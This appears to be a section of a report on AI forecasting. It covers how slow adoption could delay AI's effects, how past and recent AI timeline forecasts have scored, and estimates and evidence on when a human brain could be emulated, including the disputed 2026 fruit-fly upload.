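To be transformative, AI has to change society, which could take much longer than building the technology. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products, and both from adopting those products and reorganising work around them. They expect the full effects to take decades, as electricity's did, because people, companies and laws would still change slowly even with better models, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

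If they are right, a forecaster has to add a delay to the date AI gains the capability. Suppose AI can do most work by 2030 and society takes 5 to 30 years to adapt. The transformation then comes between 2035 and 2060, even if the 2030 date is certain. Grace's surveys can't narrow the delay, because respondents were told to ignore adoption.

Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025 and had still not had a large effect on GDP or employment by October 2026. The effect may be small because AI isn't yet good enough, rather than because companies are slow to use it. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that none of six leading models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee when tested on real tasks from its own staff's work. 80,000 Hours argues that AI's unreliability on long and poorly defined projects is enough to explain why it hasn't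 replaced most workers, without any delay in adoption. We therefore can't infer much from the slow start about how quickly companies would adopt an AI that could do the whole job.

An AI that can fully replace a remote worker might spread much faster than electricity did, because it could use the same software and take the same instructions as the worker. Factories had to rebuild their production lines to benefit from electric motors. Spending on the leading developers' AI has also grown faster each year, from threefold growth in 2024 to a rate of 5.5-fold in the first nine months of 2026. That is quick adoption by historical standards, although much of the spending may come from software companies, which can change more easily than hospitals or courts.

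The argument from slow adoption is weakest inside AI companies. They use their own models in their research, so they don't have to wait for customers or regulators before AI speeds up AI development. Slow adoption elsewhere could delay the effect on most people's jobs by decades without delaying superintelligence. But it would still delay any progress that depends on the outside world. 80,000 Hours notes that innovation may require learning by doing across the whole economy, with robots as well as software, and that some skills may take years of real-world data to learn. It thinks obstacles like these could push AGI itself into the late 2030s.

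## How accurate have past forecasts been?

We can now score many older forecasts, and some recent ones about smaller steps, because their dates have passed, but we can't yet score a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2035. The best-known predictions of the 1950s and 1960s were decades too early, whereas since 2025 most forecasts of AI progress have been too late.

### Simon's and Minsky's predictions

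In a 1960 essay, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date this sentence to 1965, when Simon reprinted the essay in a book. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their sources for Open Philanthropy, doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon wrote that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and face-to-face service. Langlois (2002) finds in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* that the essay's predictions have held up remarkably well.

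But people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, as long as the machines' lead is even larger in other jobs. Simon could therefore have expected machines to be capable of every job and people to keep some of them. He predicted the division of labour well but expected the technology far too early. In a 1957 talk he had also said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

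Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016, before any machine had done so. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Both quotations are genuine, but the most famous one attributed to him probably isn't. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald", and a researcher who had spent a lot of time with the reporter said that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context.

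Other scientists were more cautious. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought in the early 1960s that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later. More than half were too early, but far less so than Simon. After about 1973, few experts gave dates. Muehlhauser notes that a later search found only three predictions published between 1971 and 1992, and he thinks the AI boom of the 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks.

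### Is AI always twenty years away?

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this old joke on 257 predictions that two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, had gathered from publications since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. If a prediction gave a date only for AI below or above human level, he used that date unchanged.

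The predictions clustered 16 to 25 years ahead, a range that included 21 of the 62 classed as expert and 13 of the 33 classed as non-expert. One common explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the work seem important but far enough away that a wrong prediction won't embarrass anyone during their career. Another theory, that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, fit the data poorly. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

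Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, but this conclusion resulted from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the public data had no column for expertise. The paper had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. An expert who used a model was therefore counted as a non-expert, and several people, including Moravec and Kurzweil, were in both groups. Both authors accepted the correction, and Armstrong reclassified the predictions according to who had made them.

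| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

AI researchers in general were much less optimistic than those working on AGI. Armstrong still saw a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except the last, though each group made few predictions.

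The paper's other worrying finding was that 15 predictions whose dates had already passed looked much like the whole collection, so current ones might be just as wrong. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that short-range predictions have had more chance to fail. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, all three groups of 10-year predictions have failed, but only two groups of 20-year predictions and one of 30-year predictions. Half of the failures are 10-year predictions, although those were only a third of all predictions. If the failures instead look like the whole collection, people's predictions must have changed over time.

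AI Impacts compared a collection of predictions and found that those made before and after 2000 put AI about equally far ahead, which may mean that forecasters learned little in between. But the collection draws on a narrow set of people: according to Muehlhauser, about 70% of its individual forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists from the 1990s, or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Some of the forecasts may also still prove right. A forecast made in 2012 that AI was 16 to 25 years away put its arrival between 2028 and 2037, and many current forecasts fall in the same period.

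### When to trust an expert's judgement

The spreadsheet error doesn't affect Armstrong and Sotala's argument about expertise, which they took from psychological research. Experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly, can break them into parts and quickly find out whether they were right. AGI will arrive only once, and in 2012 a forecaster could expect to wait decades for any feedback.

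The kind of work that remains also matters. People can roughly estimate how long a large project will take if it needs only money and effort, which the paper calls "grind". Video games often come out late, but rarely decades late. New insights are much harder to predict. The paper's example is the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had then failed to prove for a century and a half, and they could not say how much longer a proof would take. Forecasters who base a date on computing power assume that only grind remains, and many never argued for that assumption.

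Armstrong and Sotala advised forecasters to divide the problem into parts, use explicit models and test themselves on short-term predictions, and many forecasters now do all three.

### Forecasts that came too late

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Some came from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult math problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming.

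| Forecast | Who made it | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks that AI assists, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
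| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

Todd had expected more progress on the two tests than most of the panel did, so the typical forecast was even further off. The mathematics forecast is the median from a survey of over 1,000 researchers, who considered problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, about 28 years ahead of the median, and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. He had given AI a 7% chance of reaching this milestone by the end of 2027.

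He gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't appreciate that low test scores tend to multiply rather than rise by a fixed number of points. An improvement that takes a score from 2% to 4% would take a score of 10% to 20%, not 12%.

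The panel seems to have made the first mistake again in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked it to forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours 6 minutes.

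Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, the average since 2019. At the 131-day doubling time METR found for the period since 2023, the horizon would reach about 5.8 hours by the end of the year. Todd predicted six hours, and in October he thought that was on track. The panel therefore probably expected a return to the old trend, though a single strong model can also exceed any trend for a while.

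Some groups underestimated AI progress, but the people who answered AI Digest's open survey about 2025 erred in both directions, according to Epoch AI's scoring. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%. They were too low on a cybersecurity test (forecast 62%, actual 82%) and too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems (forecast 88%, actual 81%). Their worst error was on the combined revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They expected $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

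Very bold predictions have a worse record. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent forecasts and found only one correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would soon be obsolete. The site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing claims, so its score is weak evidence about ordinary forecasts. Outspoken sceptics have also done badly. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* checked a November 2024 talk in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but Meta's revenue rose 22% the next year.

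### How AI 2027 scored

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions that Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, could compare its whole schedule with events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated a pace for each numerical prediction, where 100% means that events kept up with the scenario and 50% means that they moved half as fast. For example, the scenario had a leading AI company worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI was worth that much in October, about six months after publication, so a simple calculation gives a pace of roughly a third.

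In February 2026 the overall pace was about 65%. Averaging the predictions without first grouping them into categories gave 75%, but the authors considered this a worse measure. By August, with more data, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70–90%.

The results for individual measures varied a lot. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario at the end of 2025, at a yearly rate of $20 billion instead of the predicted $18 billion. By September 2026, Anthropic's was about $65 billion, while the scenario had predicted $38 billion for the largest company. But scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, while the scenario had predicted 85%.

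The measured pace also depends on which version of the forecast the authors compare with reality. Time horizons were growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of their April 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error. The authors graded their own work, but they published every prediction and result so that others could check it.

Even at 65% of the scenario's pace, the lowest overall score, the step from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo shifted this period to mid-2028 through mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. Both calculations assume that test scores and revenue in 2025 measured progress toward those events.

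### Does a good record make an AGI date more believable?

Accurate forecasts of test scores are evidence about when AGI will arrive only if people with the right AGI date are better at forecasting test scores. The AI Digest survey suggests the connection is weak. Epoch AI found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored slightly worse than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily have been chance.

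People can agree about test scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose AGI dates were decades apart largely because Erdil thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close AGI is. Someone might think an early and a late AGI date are equally likely, and that fast progress on benchmarks had a 60% chance of happening if the early date is right and a 40% chance if the late one is. Seeing that progress should raise their probability for the early date modestly, from 50% to 60%.

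There is still a reasonable case for trusting the forecasters who did best, because they used explicit models, got feedback and corrected their mistakes. They forecast both revenue and test scores well, and customers don't pay for high scores alone. The mathematics forecast was also of an arrival date, and the experts' median seems to have been wrong by decades.

Superforecasters have also moved toward earlier dates. In a 2022 tournament that Hadshar describes, they gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would agree by 2050 that AGI existed. The panel's superforecasters now give about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, though under a different definition. For 2050, however, the tournament's experts gave 45.5% and the panel's experts give about 40%. If the two questions are roughly comparable, superforecasters now expect AGI about as soon as experts do, while experts' expectations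 have hardly changed even though they underestimated recent progress.

The argument against relying on this record is that it covers only eighteen months and its successes aren't independent. Mathematics, programming and time horizons all improved quickly for overlapping reasons, so anyone who expected one period of rapid progress would have been right about all three. Some of the best forecasters in a large group will have been lucky. The cautious forecasters were also right about some things. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

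Simon and Minsky had also seen machines make real progress, but they wrongly assumed that the remaining problems were like the ones researchers had already solved. A 1982 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes calls this the "first-step fallacy". Today's forecasters have much better data, but they could make the same mistake if AGI requires abilities that current tests don't measure.

The recent record is therefore a good reason to expect faster progress over the next year or two than cautious forecasters predict, but a weaker reason to prefer any particular date for AGI. Kokotajlo and Lifland graded *AI 2027* together, yet they disagree about when the Automated Coder will arrive. In the August update by Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after April 2030, while Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

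## When could a human brain be emulated?

Most of the forecasts so far are for AI that engineers design and train. Whole-brain emulation would instead reproduce an existing brain in a computer, so its date depends on progress in microscopy and biology as well as computing. Forecasts for a human emulation range from the late 2040s to the early 22nd century. Nobody has produced a convincing emulation of even a millimetre-long worm, although biologists have had a map of its 302 neurons since 1986.

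### What an emulation needs

An emulation has to behave like the original brain for the same internal reasons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a simulation, which only has to match the brain's outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would recall the real memory or report that it had none. More training on the same diary wouldn't help, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

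Building an emulation takes three things:

- A scan of the brain, including its connectome, the complete wiring diagram of its neurons. Researchers preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.
- Rules for how neurons behave and change. A wiring diagram doesn't give the exact strength of each connection or how experience alters it. Researchers learn this mostly by recording and stimulating neurons in living animals.
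- Enough computing power to apply the rules to every neuron, with a simulated body and surroundings for the brain to control and sense.

In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that a brain could be emulated without anyone understanding how it produces thought. If the parts and their local rules are right, the brain's overall behaviour will follow. They saw this as an advantage over AI, where researchers had no clear measure of how far they were from success.

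Sandberg and Bostrom assume what they call scale separation, which means that below some scale, simple rules can replace the fine detail without changing how the brain behaves. Computers have this property, so a programmer can emulate an old computer by tracking its bits, without modelling the electric currents in its circuits. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulating the brain would be infeasible if it has no such scale.

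### The 2008 roadmap

The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules to quantum interactions. For eight of them, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed and the earliest year in which $1 million would buy it. Levels 5 to 9 each include everything in the level before it.

| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP per second | Year, faster price trend | Year, slower price trend |
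|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | Each neuron's spikes (electrical pulses) and connections | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents in each part of a neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| 7 | Proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 2048 | 2093 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2052 | 2100 |
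| 9 | Locations of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 2063 | 2119 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

The level 5 estimate divides the brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ compartments, each needing about 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates a second. That gives 10²² FLOP per second, ten million times the figure Cotra uses as a yardstick for AI training. Her figure estimates the brain's useful computation, not the work of reproducing its biology.

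The two columns of dates come from different price records. Computing power per dollar rose tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for ordinary computers. Epoch AI's recent estimate of 1.5-fold growth a year means a tenfold rise every 5.7 years, which is closer to the slower trend. A $1 billion project could buy 1,000 times as much computing power as a $1 million one, so it could start 11 years earlier on the supercomputer trend or 19 years earlier on the ordinary-computer trend.

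In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, most of the experts thought that an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. The computing power required differs by a factor of ten million across those levels, and the estimated dates range from 2019 to 2087. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century. The faster trend gives 2033 for $1 million, and the slower one gives 2049 for $1 billion.

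These dates cover the hardware alone, and later experience suggests that hardware wasn't the main obstacle. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought computers were already powerful enough to emulate the brains of snails, ants and fruit flies. They saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation, but eighteen years later nobody has succeeded. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the workshop, gave a likely reason in MIRI's *Randal Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014). He said their document wasn't really a roadmap because it dealt almost entirely with scanning the brain's structure and didn't explain how researchers would work out what each part does.

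Some of the hardware dates were also too early. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) describes a test of a basic human-scale model on about 14,000 graphics chips, which cost far more than $1 million. The model ran 120 times slower than a real brain because the chips could not exchange data fast enough. The roadmap based its dates for processing power only on how much arithmetic computers could do, but Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory and the connections between chips are now the main hardware limits for mammal-sized brains.

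### Sandberg's model of the arrival date

A forecast also has to allow for the time that scanning and neuroscience will take. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, combined them with the hardware estimates. A Monte Carlo model repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs and counts how often each result occurs. Sandberg ran his 100,000 times, with these steps in each run:

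1. Choose a level of detail at random, usually close to level 5, and find the computing power it needs.
2. Choose a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with every tenfold range equally likely.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve to a random sample of past computing prices and extend it. The hardware is ready when the budget can buy enough computing power.
4. Choose a year within the next 30 when industrial-scale research on brain scanning begins.
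5. Add a delay for scanning, drawn from a distribution with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10. If the number is negative, drop the minus sign.
6. Add a separate delay for neuroscience, counted from the same start, with a standard deviation of 30 years.
7. Take the latest of the dates for hardware, scanning and neuroscience.

Suppose that in one run, research starts in 2030, scanning takes 12 years, neuroscience takes 25 years and the hardware is ready in 2048. The emulation arrives in 2055, when the neuroscience is finished. Cheaper computers or a better microscope would not bring that date forward.

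Brain emulation requires hardware, scanning and neuroscience all to be ready, so its forecast date is later than the date for any one of them. If each had an independent 50% chance of being ready by 2050, the chance that all three were ready would be only 12.5%. In Sandberg's model, scanning and neuroscience are not fully independent because they share a starting date, but the effect is similar.

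If emulation ever arrives, the model gives a 2.4% chance of it arriving before 2040, 25% by 2053, 50% by 2064 and 75% by 2080. In 20% of the runs, computers never became powerful enough. Counting those runs as failures lowers the chance by 2064 to 40% and moves the median to about 2072. The adjusted figures still leave out the possibility that scans can't capture the necessary information, or that brains do something computers can't reproduce. Sandberg saw no way to estimate how likely that is.

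Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of the successful runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. The order would affect how much warning people get. If hardware comes last, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals and will be waiting for computers that can handle a human brain. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could follow decades of apparent failure, when computers are already powerful enough to run many copies of an emulated brain.

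Sandberg wrote that readers should take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", since most of the inputs were his own guesses. He considered the neuroscience delay the hardest to estimate. Forecasters usually compare a project with similar ones, but nobody will know which projects this one resembles until researchers have solved much of the problem.

### How the price of computing changes the date

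Sandberg also ran the model with different assumptions about computing prices. Everything else stayed the same.

| Price data and curve | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by | Runs that never get enough hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee, S-shaped | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% |
| Nordhaus, S-shaped | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% |
| Plain exponential | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | None |

The dates in the table can be misleading because they apply only to successful runs. The data from the economist William Nordhaus give the earliest median, five years before the median from the Koh and Magee data. But more than half of the Nordhaus runs never succeed, so the overall chance of emulation never reaches 50% with those data. The overall chance by 2059 is about 25% with the Nordhaus data and about 31% with the Koh and Magee data.

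The exponential gives much later dates than the S-shaped curve, even though it never levels off, because Sandberg fitted it to the whole price record and it therefore misses the faster improvement after 2000. With this exponential, hardware is usually the last requirement to be met. With a steeper one, sufficient hardware would arrive earlier, and the date would depend mostly on scanning and neuroscience.

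The economist Robin Hanson objected to the S-shaped curve in an earlier version of the paper, which used the Nordhaus data and, as he quoted it, gave a median of 2059. In that version, the cost of computing approached a permanent minimum by about 2040. Hanson could believe that costs would fall more slowly, but not that they would soon stop falling forever while computers were still more expensive than brains, which evolution seems far from having optimised. He also complained that the model left out the budget growth that would come with a growing economy.

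Sandberg's version 1.2 partly answers this objection. It adds the exponential curve, which has no minimum cost, and uses the Koh and Magee data for its main result. The share of runs that never succeed falls from 51% to 20%, but the budget still can't exceed $1 billion.

Hanson's argument is a good reason to doubt that emulation will always be too expensive, but accepting it doesn't necessarily make the median date earlier. If the 51% of runs that failed in the Nordhaus version all succeeded after 2100, the median would move from 2059 to some time after 2100, because it would now include those late arrivals. Larger budgets would make the median earlier, since under the roadmap's price trends each tenfold increase in the budget brings the hardware date forward by about four to six years.

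### What researchers can scan and record

Mapping a brain now costs far less per neuron than it once did. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100. Faster microscopes and AI that traces neurons explain much of the drop. Mouse neurons are larger and more complicated, and Schons estimates that mapping them costs more than $1,000 each.

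A human brain has 86 billion neurons, so mapping one at $100 per neuron would cost $8.6 trillion. To do it for $10 billion, researchers would have to cut the cost nearly a thousandfold further, to about 12 cents per neuron. At the average rate of decline since 1986, this would take about 50 years. That rate is based on only two data points, from different animals, and the tracing software could now improve much faster.

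Most of the remaining labour goes into correcting the software's mistakes. According to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, a 2026 map of a male fruit fly's nervous system took the equivalent of 44 years of human work. At the same rate per neuron, mapping a human brain would take about 23 million years of work, so software would have to do nearly all of this work too.

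The fly maps are now very good. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium completed a map of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons. AZoLifeSciences' *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* (2026) reports on a June map of about 160,000 neurons that also includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The male map followed in September. Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) describes it as the largest yet, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons.

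Recording what neurons do is harder. The next table shows Schons's 2025 estimates of the share of neurons that researchers had recorded individually, alongside the state of mapping in late 2026.

| Animal | Neurons | Share recorded | Wiring map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | 50% | Complete |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | 80% | People are still correcting it |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | 1% | Complete |
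| Mouse | 70 million | 2% | Small parts only |
| Human | 86 billion | About 0% | Small parts only |

Even the highest figures overstate what researchers know, because many of the recordings are too short, or too slow to separate one spike from the next. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-spike precision. Researchers can record about a hundred times as much data as they could in 2008, but Schons thinks reliable recording of a whole mouse brain may not come until late this century, if ever.

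Researchers will therefore probably be able to map a large brain long before they can record all of its activity. To emulate it, they would have to predict how each neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules, and nobody knows how to do this reliably. Electron microscopes reveal little about which molecules are present. In a newer method, expansion microscopy, researchers label proteins in the tissue and swell it until an ordinary light microscope can resolve the connections between neurons.

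Data on both the structure and the activity of the same animal's brain would also help, because researchers could test their predictions against them. In 2025 such data were extremely rare. Januszewski and Jain report that their team has since released a preliminary dataset for a larval zebrafish.

### Models of worms, fish, flies and mice

The worm is the clearest evidence that a wiring diagram is not enough to emulate a brain. In the 2010s, the OpenWorm project combined the worm's connections with models of its cells and body, and a newer Chinese model, BAAIWorm, can crawl in response to simulated surroundings. Schons describes the models' behaviour as limited in range and often inaccurate. The worm project has had little money, so forty years without an emulation may partly reflect a lack of effort. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on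 brain emulation.

The fly model has been more successful with less detail. The model of the fly's brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 gives every neuron the same electrical properties. Each neuron adds up its inputs, slowly loses charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. The strength of each connection is the number of synapses multiplied by one constant for the whole brain (Mineault 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). The model still correctly identified circuits that real flies use for feeding and grooming.

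This is encouraging for emulation at level 4, at least for flies. But Mineault notes that flies are born with much of their wiring specialised for particular functions, whereas learning determines more of what a mammal's cortex does. A method that works for a fly's feeding circuit may therefore not work for a person's memories.

Models of mammals cover only parts of the brain. The Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, reported in May 2026 that scientists had modelled 230,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex. The Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005, published models of up to 4.2 million rat neurons, well under a tenth of the brain. By 2025, the largest piece of rodent brain imaged in enough detail to map its connections was about a cubic millimetre, so researchers have to guess many of the connections in these models. The European Union's Human Brain Project later took on Blue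 Brain's goals. It had about €1 billion over ten years and also fell short of several aims. More money would probably speed up the field but wouldn't guarantee an emulation.

### The disputed fly upload

On 8 March 2026, Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. A video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and eating, with its brain activity displayed alongside. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), he claimed "91% behavior accuracy" using a wiring diagram, connection strengths, a map of which neurons excite or inhibit others, and a simple neuron model.

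Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a more cautious account. The team had connected Shiu's brain model to an existing model of the fly's body, and the two exchanged signals every 15 milliseconds:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates how the activity spreads.
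3. The program reads a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns their activity into instructions such as "walk forward" or "groom".
4. Separate controllers, which already know how to walk like a fly, move the legs. The movement changes what the fly senses next.

The team had chosen some of the links between brain and body by hand. The visual activity in the video had little effect on what the fly did, and the model largely lacked learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

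The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, published later that month, argues that the body controllers produced most of the simulated fly's behavior. A real fly uses about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord to turn commands into leg movements, and Eon's model had none of them. A script with three rules (groom if dusty, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. The brain model might still be doing something realistic, but we can't tell from the video.

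Andregg replied that uploading comes in degrees. But by that standard, according to the essay, Shiu's original model was already a partial upload, and so is any model that uses real wiring.

Researchers at the University of Washington made the same criticism with an experiment. For *The digital sphinx* (2026), they connected a model of the worm's nervous system to the virtual fly body and trained a network to translate between them. The fly walked, even though worms have no legs. The preprint appeared two weeks after Eon's announcement, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*.

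Reviewers for the journal eLife agreed that realistic movement doesn't prove that the brain model is realistic. But they noted that worms also move rhythmically, so the worm's circuits may have helped. They suggested repeating the experiment with a scrambled or random network. If the fly walked just as well, the worm's wiring would not explain the walking. The same test would be useful for any fly model whose makers say its behaviour comes from the connectome.

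More demonstrations followed the release of the male connectome in September, including a simulated fly that played the video game Beat Saber. Its creator said it had trained too heavily on one song and couldn't play others. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could examine did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The new maps include the nerve cord, so future models could use the fly's own circuits instead of borrowed controllers.

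Some of the disagreement is about how exact an emulation must be. One commenter on the essay argued that brains have evolved to tolerate noise, and that individual neurons matter less in larger brains, so a rough copy might work quite well. Another replied that random errors tend to cancel out, but errors that affect every neuron in the same way don't. For example, a tiny dose of LSD changes how the whole brain behaves. A model that omits an important chemical signal might work normally until that signal matters.

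The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, responded to the episode by calling for agreed criteria for success. Without them, forecasts are hard to compare. In May, the Allen Institute reported estimates of three to eight years for full emulations of a fly and a zebrafish. According to the March essay, much of the fly neuroscience community had thought an upload was probably decades away. By the essay's standard, an uploaded fly should do everything the original could, including in new situations, which may be stricter than the standard behind the Allen Institute's estimates.

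### From a mouse to a human

In an article published alongside the 2025 report, Schons estimated that the first convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that the first human one would cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He called these figures optimistic, and they assume that researchers first emulate a brain with fewer than a million neurons. He thought costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, which could delay the human one until the late 2090s.

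Sandberg's model gives only about a one in six chance of emulation by 2048, even assuming it eventually arrives. His median of 2064 is close to Schons's date with a delay of nearly 20 years. The Allen Institute's estimate for a human brain, "a few decades away", is compatible with both. These forecasts provide little independent support for one another, because Schons led the 2025 report that the institute's article is about.

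AI could make the work faster. It already traces neurons, and it might design better experiments and models. But Schons doubts that the whole project would speed up as much as these tasks, because many steps involve handling tissue and have to happen in order. Chemicals take time to spread through a brain, and researchers have to test each method on animals before they use it on a human brain, which they can scan only once.

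Neuroscience now looks more likely to be the bottleneck than the 35% chance Sandberg gave it in 2014. According to Schons, a modern laptop can comfortably run an insect-sized brain model, and researchers have fully mapped the fly's wiring, yet nobody has emulated a fly. Hardware could still be the last obstacle to emulating a human brain, which is much larger, but only if researchers first solve the problems that are holding up fly emulation.

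### Learning over hours and days

How a brain changes is the least understood of these problems. A neuron responds to a signal within milliseconds, and biologists have good equations for that. Its connections also strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and over days and weeks it grows new ones and loses others. Most whole-brain models leave out these slower changes and keep every connection as it was in the scan. Such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form lasting memories or learn a new skill.

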